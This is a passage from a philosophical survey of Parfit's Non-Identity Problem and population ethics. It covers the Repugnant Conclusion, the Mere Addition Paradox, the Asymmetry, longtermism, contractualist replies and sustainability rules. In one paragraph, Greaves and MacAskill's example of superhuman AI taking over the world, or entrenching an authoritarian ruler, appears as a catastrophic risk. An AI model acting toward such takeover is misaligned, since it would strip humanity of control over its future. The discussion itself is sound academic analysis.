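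This principle implies no objection to Depletion, and it can also contradict itself. Suppose that in one outcome Jack has a miserable life and Jill never exists, while in a second outcome Jill has a miserable life and Jack never exists. The principle implies that the first outcome is worse than the second, because Jack's life is bad for him. It also implies that the second is worse than the first, because Jill's life is bad for her.

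Parfit's Wide Principles instead compare how good each outcome would be for the people who would live in it. The girl benefits her son by having him, but she would have benefited a different child more by waiting. Depletion benefits the people who later live, but less than Conservation would have benefited other people. The Wide Principles therefore imply Q on the basis of what is good for people.

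This hardly vindicates the person-affecting view. Many people accept that view because they think a bad choice must have a victim, but under the Wide Principles a choice can be bad without one. Adams also notes that these principles differ little in practice from impersonal principles about the sum or average of well-being. Still, the Wide Principles show that we can reject the claim that "what is bad must be bad for someone" and still explain beneficence by what is good for people.

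### When the numbers differ

Under the Wide Total Principle, we should give people the greatest total benefit, and under the Wide Average Principle, the greatest average benefit. The following figures are illustrative, because Parfit thought we can compare lives only roughly. Any life above 0 is worth living.

| Outcome | Who lives | Total (billions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
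| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 40 | 1,400 | 70 |
| B | 20 billion people at 76 | 1,520 | 76 |

On the Total Principle, B is better than A, because twice as many people have more than half as much each. This reasoning can be repeated indefinitely. Forty billion people at level 58 would be better still, with a total of 2,320 billion. We can also compare A directly with Z, a population of two trillion people at level 1. On this principle Z is better than A, because its total is 2,000 billion, twice that of A, although its people have lives barely worth living. For any other large population with very good lives, we can likewise imagine a larger one that is better on this principle though its people's lives are barely worth living, which gives us the Repugnant Conclusion.

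Critics often object that the Total Principle treats people as mere containers for happiness. This is a natural objection to the impersonal version. The Wide Total Principle also implies that Z is better than A, but it counts benefits to people, so Parfit thinks it is harder to reject. The Narrow Principle does not explain why Z would be worse than A either. Z is not bad for anyone who lives in it, so the principle implies that Z is no worse.

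The Average Principle ranks A above B and Z, but it has absurd implications. If the ancient Egyptians had very good lives, it becomes more likely that having a child today will lower the average quality of all the lives ever lived. But how well the ancient Egyptians lived is irrelevant to whether we should have children. Worse, if people live in a hell where the average is -100, and any children they have will live at -99, the principle implies that they should have these children, because this would raise the average.

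### The Mere Addition Paradox

A+ causes a different problem. It contains everyone in A, just as well off as before, and ten billion extra people whose lives are worth living. The two groups live on either side of an ocean that nobody has crossed and do not know about each other, so neither treats the other unjustly. Parfit finds it natural to believe three things:

- B is worse than A, because everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A.
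- A+ is not worse than A, because the extra people have lives worth living and affect nobody else.
- B is better than A+, because the worse-off group gains 36 each while the better-off group loses only 24 each.

These beliefs are inconsistent. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A must be better than A+. To deny that B is better than A+, we would have to give priority to the people who are already best off, which Parfit calls the Elitist View. To claim that A+ is worse than A, we would have to believe it would have been better if the extra people had never lived.

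Giving up the belief that B is worse than A does not immediately commit us to the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit compares a novelist with two poets. It may be that neither poet is a worse writer than the novelist, even if one poet is slightly better than the other. In the same way, B may not be worse than A, and C may not be worse than B, even though C is worse than A.

Parfit then gives a version of the argument that avoids this escape. It starts with two groups of ten billion people, all extremely well off. In the first change, everyone in both groups becomes even better off, and a vast number of isolated groups are added whose lives are poor but not so poor that it is bad in itself for anyone to live them. This seems to be an improvement. In each later change, some of the worst-off groups gain a lot while the best-off groups lose a little. Each of these changes also seems to be an improvement,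 and "better than" is transitive, so the final outcome, in which everyone has a poor life, is better than the first.

Adams tries to block both versions. In the first, Parfit assumes that a single population of B's size and quality is exactly as good as two isolated populations at the same level. Adams thinks that we can compare these only roughly, so we cannot infer that B is not worse than A. But Adams accepts that the two isolated populations together are not worse than A. This is nearly as surprising, since everyone in them still has 76 instead of 100, and being separated does not make their lives better.

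Adams has a better reply to the second version. Raising some of the worst-off groups by a lot while making the best-off slightly worse off seems good because more people are then well off, the average is higher and there is less inequality. But the original outcome, with only two groups, also had a much higher average and less inequality than the outcome with the vast number of poor groups. If these considerations are decisive later in the argument, it is unclear why they did not count against adding the poor groups. Parfit would answer that adding people who have lives worth living differs from letting existing people become worse off, so the dispute still depends largely on whether mere addition can be bad.

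### The search for Theory X

One could also try to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by limiting how much value extra happy lives can add in any period. Limiting the badness of suffering is much less plausible, because one more person in agony is always just as bad. Parfit tests a view that limits the first but not the second. He considers an enormous number of people with wonderful lives, except that one in every ten billion has a disease that makes his life not worth living. If each ten billion live in a different century, the outcome is very good. If everyone lives in the same century, the value of the good lives reaches its limit while the badness of the suffering keeps growing, so the outcome is very bad. Parfit calls this the Absurd Conclusion, because every life could be exactly the same in both outcomes.

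Adams proposes to keep the limit and add another. Once there are enough people, more people at the same levels do not make things better, and if those levels are "not too bad", more people do not make things worse. This avoids the Absurd Conclusion, but it implies that a million wretched lives may be no worse than one if the population is a million times larger. Parfit could not accept this because he thought the badness of extra suffering never declines.

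By the end of the book, Parfit had four requirements for Theory X:

1. It must solve the Non-Identity Problem.
2. It must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.
3. It must avoid the Absurd Conclusion.
4. It must solve the Mere Addition Paradox.

He admitted that he had failed to find such a theory, but believed that others could succeed if they tried.

Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed one well-known candidate, critical-level utilitarianism, in 1984. On this view, each life contributes its welfare minus some critical level above 0 to the value of the outcome. If we set that level at 60, A scores 400 billion, B scores 320 billion and A+ scores 200 billion. This solves the paradox by making A+ worse than A. But adding ten billion people at 40, whose lives are worth living, makes the outcome worse by 200 billion, while adding one billion people at -10, whose lives are miserable, makes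 it worse by only 70 billion. Gustaf Arrhenius called this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. Lowering the critical level makes it less severe, but at any level below 52 the original problem returns, because B is again better than A.

In his 2017 paper, Parfit returned to person-affecting principles. On his Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. Z then benefits people more in total than A but benefits each person far less, so we can still judge Z worse overall. This matches what many people think about both cases. But the principle doesn't specify how to weigh the two considerations against each other, and the paradoxes arise when we try to do so consistently.

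Other philosophers have questioned the second requirement. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, though not all of them accepted the conclusion itself. If they are right, the Total Principle becomes a serious candidate again. It implies Q, gives people equal weight whatever century they live in, and resolves the Mere Addition Paradox by ranking B above A+ and A+ above A. Parfit would then have found a simple version of Theory X early in his search and rejected it for a bad reason.

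### Whether the answer must come from beneficence

Adams doubts that we can rank whole futures with different people, different population sizes and very different societies. He suggests starting from a commitment to the future of humanity, which he describes as a vast project that people generally share. The project includes the search for knowledge and a more just society, the traditions we belong to, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren. This commitment gives us reason to avoid policies that would damage the project, whoever would be alive to continue it. Adams thinks that we owe the project some loyalty and that caring about it is not morally optional.

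This explains well why we should care about a catastrophe that leaves distant people unable to continue what we value. It also captures our concern for how the future develops from the present, which comparisons of well-being leave out. But it does little to explain the case of the 14-year-old girl, because one child's bad start in life doesn't threaten the human project. It is also unclear how strongly it counts against Lesser Depletion, where later people are much better off than we are and might carry on the project very successfully.

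Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, think that Parfit goes wrong by considering only reasons to bring about better outcomes, either for someone in particular or overall. They argue that people also have claims on one another to respectful treatment, which they call "second-personal", following Stephen Darwall. A surgeon who operates on a sleeping woman's face without her consent wrongs her, even if she likes the result. Similarly, if a child is glad to exist, we can infer that he is better off existing, but not that his mother respected his claims.

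In Hurley and Weinberg's main example, Smith has a serious disease that he would no longer be able to transmit if he waited. He has sex with Jones without telling her, infects her, and fathers a child who is born with the disease. If he had waited, or even spent a few minutes putting on a condom, that child would never have existed. Hurley and Weinberg think that Smith wrongs Jones and the child in the same way, by putting his own gratification ahead of their claims. They conclude that non-identity is a problem for people who consider only outcomes, but not for those who recognize such claims. They add that both sides can accept Q's verdict that it would have been better if the girl had waited.

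Smith plausibly shows contempt for any child he might have. But unlike Jones, who could have remained healthy, this child could not have been born healthy, so it is less clear what the child's claim required Smith to do *for him*. Hurley and Weinberg say the standard of care for creating people should depend partly on whether one could easily do better for future persons, but they do not set that standard. In Smith's case, as in Ruth's, doing better would have meant having a different child. Their account may explain why the actual child can resent what Smith did, but to decide whether Smith took enough care, they too have to consider the child he could have had instead.

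## What the problem means for obligations to future people and for longtermism

The deaths under the Risky Policy come many centuries after the choice that causes them. Parfit thinks this delay has no moral importance in itself. In an appendix, he argues against the social discount rate, which gives costs and benefits less weight the later they come. At 5% a year, a death next year counts about 37 billion times (1.05^499) as much as a death in 500 years, so a government could treat the Risky Policy's victims as trivial.

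Parfit agrees that the future often differs from the present in ways that matter, but he thinks we should take account of those differences directly. Predictions about the distant future are more often wrong, so we should give less weight to the less likely ones. This is no reason to give less weight to deaths we can predict confidently. If our successors are richer, an extra dollar will do them less good, but their deaths will be just as bad. We may also owe more to our own children than to strangers, and perhaps a little less to each later generation. Parfit replies that such ties do not excuse grave harm. If a government expects fallout from its nuclear tests to kill several people, it should not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that they kill foreigners instead.

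In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that our effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. They admit that their argument fails if we discount future well-being at even a modest annual rate just because it comes later. Almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of experts on the subject favored a zero rate. The paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

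Rejecting the discount rate does not solve the Non-Identity Problem. Someone can agree that it makes no moral difference when an effect occurs and still think that Depletion has no bad effect, because it is worse for nobody who ever lives.

### A war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people believe the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thinks the difference between that war and extinction is *very much* greater. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so if civilization's possible history were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed.

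If we count only the deaths, and count them equally, killing the first 99% of people is 99 times as bad as killing the last 1%. But extinction also prevents all later lives. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate is that 100 trillion people are still to come. Eight billion people are alive now, so if the survivors of a war that killed 99% of them could rebuild, extinction would prevent over 12,000 times as many lives as that war would end. Whether Parfit is right therefore depends largely on whether the absence of those lives is a loss.

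Parfit says two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, such as Henry Sidgwick, would object to the vast reduction in the possible sum of happiness. Others think this sum has little value and care most about science, the arts and progress toward a just world, where the greatest achievements may still be to come. This second view resembles Adams's commitment to the human project, and it doesn't require believing that extra happy lives make things better. But it may give us little reason to prefer 100 trillion future people to a much smaller number who could achieve the same things.

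Longtermists therefore have two aims that need different arguments. One is to improve the lives of whoever will live in the future, and the other is to make sure there are future people at all. Parfit's argument about Depletion directly supports only the first.

### Climate policy

Climate policy is the most familiar example of the first aim. Like choosing Conservation, cutting emissions quickly would change who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a policy very probably will not make any particular future people better off. Instead, different people will exist, and they will be better off than those who would have lived in the hotter world.

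If the same number of people would live either way, Q implies that the hotter world is worse. On the No-Difference View, it is worse by the same amount as if the same people lived in both worlds. John Broome, a philosopher and economist, reaches a similar practical conclusion in *Climate Matters* (2012). He thinks our emissions do no injustice to people in the distant future who would not exist without those emissions, but that governments should still cut emissions to make the world better. Emissions can also harm people who are already alive, and the Non-Identity Problem does not undermine their complaint.

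The number of future people will not be exactly the same under different policies, so Q does not strictly apply. This matters little if the difference is small. Suppose ten billion people would live at level 80 under a strict climate policy, and 10.01 billion at level 60 under a lax one. Total and average well-being are both higher under the strict policy. But if climate change makes the population much larger or smaller, we need a view about the value of adding people.

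### The Happy Child and the Wretched Child

Parfit describes a woman who knows that any child she has will be so ill that he will live only a few years, in almost continuous pain. The life of this Wretched Child would be worse than nothing. Parfit also describes a couple who could have a Happy Child, whose life would be well worth living. Having him would not be worse for other people, and the couple's own reasons for and against are evenly balanced. Most people think it would be wrong to have the Wretched Child, but that the couple has no moral reason to have the Happy Child. Jeff McMahan named this pair of beliefs the Asymmetry.

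The Narrow Principle explains the Asymmetry. The Wretched Child's life would be bad for him, but if the couple stay childless, no Happy Child ever exists for whom this is bad. However, the Narrow Principle does not imply any objection to Depletion. The Wide Principles do, but they also imply that having the Happy Child would make things better, because it would give him a great benefit. So the principles that Parfit uses to solve the Non-Identity Problem make the Asymmetry harder to defend.

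The Asymmetry also undermines the most common argument for preventing extinction. If we have no reason to create happy people, the loss of trillions of happy future lives gives us no reason to prevent extinction. And if humanity survives, some people will be born with diseases so terrible that their lives are not worth living. If happy lives cannot offset these, the Asymmetry seems to give us a reason to let humanity die out.

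Melinda Roberts, who made the argument about the slave child's chances, also defends the Asymmetry. On a view she calls variabilism, a person's loss matters morally only in outcomes where that person exists. If the couple stay childless, the Happy Child misses out on a good life, but his loss does not count because he never exists. If the woman has the Wretched Child, he is worse off than if he had never existed, and his loss counts because he exists. Reviewing her book *The Existence Puzzles* (2024), Bykvist (2024) describes her as combining the idea that we ought to produce the best consequences with the seemingly conflicting idea that we should be neutral about creating happy people.

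This explains the Asymmetry clearly, but it requires us to compare existing with never existing, which some philosophers think is impossible. It also implies that the 14-year-old girl's son has no loss to complain of, since he could not have had a better life. And it does not explain why extinction seems so bad. In a draft paper, *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) examines McMahan's explanation of why human extinction would be the worst outcome and argues that it is incomplete.

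### How longtermists argue against neutrality

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill uses non-identity to argue against the idea that adding a happy person is morally neutral. Suppose a woman will have a child who suffers from migraines if she conceives now, but could have a different child without migraines if she waits. If having either child were exactly as good as having none, the two choices would be equally good. But having the child without migraines is better, so the two choices cannot both be exactly as good as having no child.

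Defenders of neutrality can answer that neither child makes the world better or worse, but that this does not make the outcomes *equally* good, since they may be incommensurable, like the novelist and the two poets. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, accepts this answer but shows that it has strange results. If two people are at levels 3 and 4, adding a third at level 1, whose life is worth living, makes things neither better nor worse. Having all three at level 3 would plausibly be better than that, since the total would be higher and everyone would be equal. So this outcome cannot be worse than the original one with two people. But the person who was at 4 is now worse off, and adding a new person has neutralized that loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

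Broome thinks climate change makes the problem acute. Global warming will probably change the size of the population a great deal. If that change is neutral and neutrality is greedy, we may have to conclude that global warming is neutral too. Steele replies that neutrality is less greedy if we compare populations of the same size by their total well-being. Added people can then neutralize losses to existing people only if they have enough total well-being to make up for those losses. But enough added people could do this even if their lives were barely worth living.

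Even this version has trouble with extinction. In 2022, Kieran Setiya argued against longtermism that if neutrality is right, the extra lives do not make the world better, so small risks of extinction do not outweigh our other concerns. Steele answers that neutrality also threatens the much more obvious judgment that peace is better than extinction. Suppose a war would kill everyone, and that in another possible future people alive now fare exactly as badly, but many later people have wonderful lives. Neutrality implies that this second future is not better than extinction, because it only adds happy people. But if the later lives are wonderful enough, it is better than a peaceful future with the same number of people. So the peaceful future cannot be better than extinction either, although it would spare billions of people alive now. This is a serious objection to neutrality as a claim about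 which outcomes are better, though someone who thinks we owe it to existing people not to kill them can still condemn the war.

Greaves and MacAskill try to avoid the dispute. They concede that preventing extinction may have little value on a person-affecting view, and turn to risks that would leave the future population large but badly off. Their main example is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human abilities, which might take over the world or help an authoritarian ruler entrench an ideology for as long as civilization lasts. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the next century, and assume that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove 1% of that risk. On their most cautious estimate of the number of future people, every $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with about 0.025 lives saved by spending $100 on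 bed nets against malaria.

People who hold person-affecting views that treat outcomes with different people as incomparable would still reject this argument. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this makes such views implausible, which is Parfit's argument about Depletion on a much larger scale. The reply works well against those views, but the figures for AI are guesses, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. The takeover example also keeps the size of the population fixed only if the AI systems that replace us have lives that can go well or badly. Otherwise, a takeover that kills everyone is extinction. The example of the authoritarian ruler avoids this difficulty, because the future people could be human.

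In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson argues that anyone who robustly rejects longtermism on moral grounds must accept severe theoretical drawbacks, probably worse than those of accepting it. Wilkinson thinks critics would do better to dispute empirical claims, such as the claim that we can predictably improve the distant future.

### Whether we must bring about the better future

Even if one future is far better, we may not be obliged to bring it about. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we are obliged to when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious moral prohibition stands in the way. In *Staking Our Future*, a response to an earlier version of their paper, Mogensen grants that the far future matters most to how good our options are, but doubts that this gives us a duty.

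Mogensen's first counterexample is a case from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station, and we can rescue him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should rescue him no matter how many viewers we annoy. But if small benefits add up, the enjoyment of enough viewers must outweigh his pain. This suggests that we need not always do what is best, even if the stakes are enormous. Mogensen does not think the case settles the dispute about longtermism, though, because future people's lives are not trivial benefits. He thinks the central issue is non-identity.

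In Mogensen's main case, Hiroko will have a blind child if she conceives now, or a different, sighted child if she waits a year. He agrees that it would be better for her to wait but denies that she must. She may have the blind child if her only alternative is to have no child, and she may have no child if her only alternative is to have the sighted one. It would be surprising if she were then forbidden to have the blind child instead of the sighted one. Mogensen admits that two permissions of this kind do not always imply the third, so he claims only that his opponents need to explain why she would be forbidden.

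One possible explanation is that Hiroko need not have a child, but if she does, she should have the child with the better life when this requires no sacrifice from her. Mogensen argues against such a duty partly by comparing her choice to that of a doctor who can save only one of two patients. The doctor is not obliged to save the patient who would recover painlessly over the one whose recovery would be painful. The comparison is weak because each patient will die if the doctor saves the other, and so has a claim to be saved. Neither of Hiroko's possible children loses anything by never existing, so there is no rival claim to justify choosing the worse outcome.

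Mogensen also has to show that Hiroko's case bears on cases with vastly larger stakes. He argues that if she may conceive without waiting once, she may do so repeatedly, and the difference in value can then grow without limit. But permissions do not always add up in this way. I may refuse any particular request for help, but that doesn't mean I may refuse all of them.

His point about normality is harder to answer. Most people think Hiroko should avoid having a blind child, but few think parents must wait to have a child with better-than-normal senses. People in the distant future will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so most improvements to their lives will resemble the second case. This is also a problem for Parfit's judgment about Lesser Depletion, in which later people live much better than we do.

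Mogensen borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that *justify* and reasons that *require* to explain how so much value could fail to create a duty. Saving a stranger at great risk to your own life justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch. But you are not required to save the stranger, even if you would otherwise spend the afternoon playing video games. The promise, however, does require you to give up the games. On Mogensen's proposed view, the goodness of a future life justifies creating it but never requires us to, while the badness of a miserable life does require us not to create it. This captures the Asymmetry and also permits humanity to continue, because the many good lives can justify creating the few miserable ones.

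In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) defends a related view on which suffering gives us a requiring reason even when it occurs within a happy life. This view can explain why Hiroko should wait if the blind child would suffer more. It is less clear how the view could explain why Lesser Depletion would be wrong if the people who live after it have less happiness, but no more suffering, than people would have had under Conservation.

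Greaves and MacAskill reply to the appeal to non-identity by arguing that governments clearly ought to fight climate change, even though most of the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born and whose identities depend on the policy. It is hard to believe that these people's welfare creates no obligation. Still, a government could have a duty to them without having to treat the far future as more important than everything else.

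### What future people could complain about

Contractualists start from what we can justify to each person. According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Rahul Kumar has argued since 2003 that we can wrong a person in this way without making them worse off. A reckless driver wrongs the pedestrian he narrowly misses, although nothing bad happens to her. Kumar thinks the relevant principles concern types of people, such as a parent and a child, and that we owe the protection of these principles to whoever turns out to fit the description. The victims of the Risky Policy can then complain that their ancestors ignored the safety of whoever would live near the waste.

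The example of the driver shows that we can wrong someone without causing a bad outcome. But the pedestrian would have been safe if the driver had been careful, whereas the Risky Policy's victims would not have existed under the Safe Policy. Kumar has to say that this fact about particular people is irrelevant to what we owe them as members of a type, which is close to what Hare and Wolf claimed.

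Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in 2016 that we owe justification to people who will exist, but not to merely possible people. A person could reasonably reject a principle that left her with a life barely worth living, even if she exists only because others followed it. Finneron-Burns's *What we owe to future people* (2024) develops a contractualist account of what one generation owes to another, which gives future people rights against very bad conditions. But she argued in a 2017 paper that people who never exist have no complaint, however many there might have been, and that extinction is wrong only because of the pain, early death and distress it would cause people who exist.

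In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran concludes that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. Contractualists usually compare individual complaints one by one, and a longtermist project typically gives each possible future person only a minute chance of a benefit. Someone dying of malaria now has a far stronger complaint. Greaves and MacAskill object that this reasoning would also count against voting, or fighting as a British soldier in the Second World War, since a single voter or soldier also did very little for any particular person. They concede in a footnote that these examples do not involve giving up a chance to save many identifiable lives. This is a large concession, because money for the far future could often have gone to people who will otherwise die soon.

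Floris (2026) argues that people who will live in the distant future already have some moral status as "expected persons", and so have rights now, though weaker ones than ours. Floris thinks that respecting these rights should still be a key moral priority.

### Comparing generations instead of people

Another way to avoid the Non-Identity Problem is to appeal to groups that survive a complete change of members. Kwan (2025), in *Ecological Sustainability*, argues that a people has a duty to itself to live sustainably, as part of governing itself over many generations. The same people persists whoever its later members are, so Depletion can be worse for it.

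Susumu Cato and Katie Steele's "What the Demands of Sustainability Can(not) Be" (*Ethics*, 2026) examines a common definition of sustainability, on which each generation must leave open the possibility that well-being will never fall from one generation to the next. According to Bykvist's (2026) summary, Cato and Steele represent each possible future as a list of numbers, one for each generation's well-being, and call a list "sustained" if the numbers never go down, regardless of who the people are.

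If we had to choose a sustained future whenever one was available, we might have to choose one that is worse than an alternative for some generations and better for none. Cato and Steele therefore consider a more careful rule, under which we may choose only futures that are both sustained and efficient, if any are available. A future is *efficient* if no available alternative is better for some generation and worse for none.

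They prove that even this rule conflicts with very plausible requirements. There must always be something we may choose, and a permissible option must remain permissible if we merely remove some of the others. Four possible futures illustrate the difficulty:

| Future | Well-being of three generations | Sustained? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1, 5, 5 | Yes |
| Growth Plus | 1, 6, 5 | No |
| Level | 3, 3, 3 | Yes |
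| Level Plus | 3, 4, 3 | No |

The rule forbids Growth Plus if the only alternative is Level, and Level Plus if the only alternative is Growth. It forbids Growth if the alternatives are Growth Plus and Level, because Growth Plus is better for one generation and worse for none, while Level is both sustained and efficient. For the same sort of reason, it forbids Level if the alternatives are Level Plus and Growth. Any option that is permissible when all four are available would have to remain permissible in these smaller sets. But the rule forbids each option in one of them, so none of the four is permissible.

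Sustainability also sets a lower standard than Parfit wanted. It can rule out Depletion if well-being later falls and a sustained, efficient alternative is available. But in Lesser Depletion, each generation might be better off than the one before, even though people under Conservation would eventually have been much better off. The earliest generations also gain slightly from Depletion, so Conservation is not better for everyone. Both futures would therefore be sustained and efficient, and the rule would not forbid Lesser Depletion.
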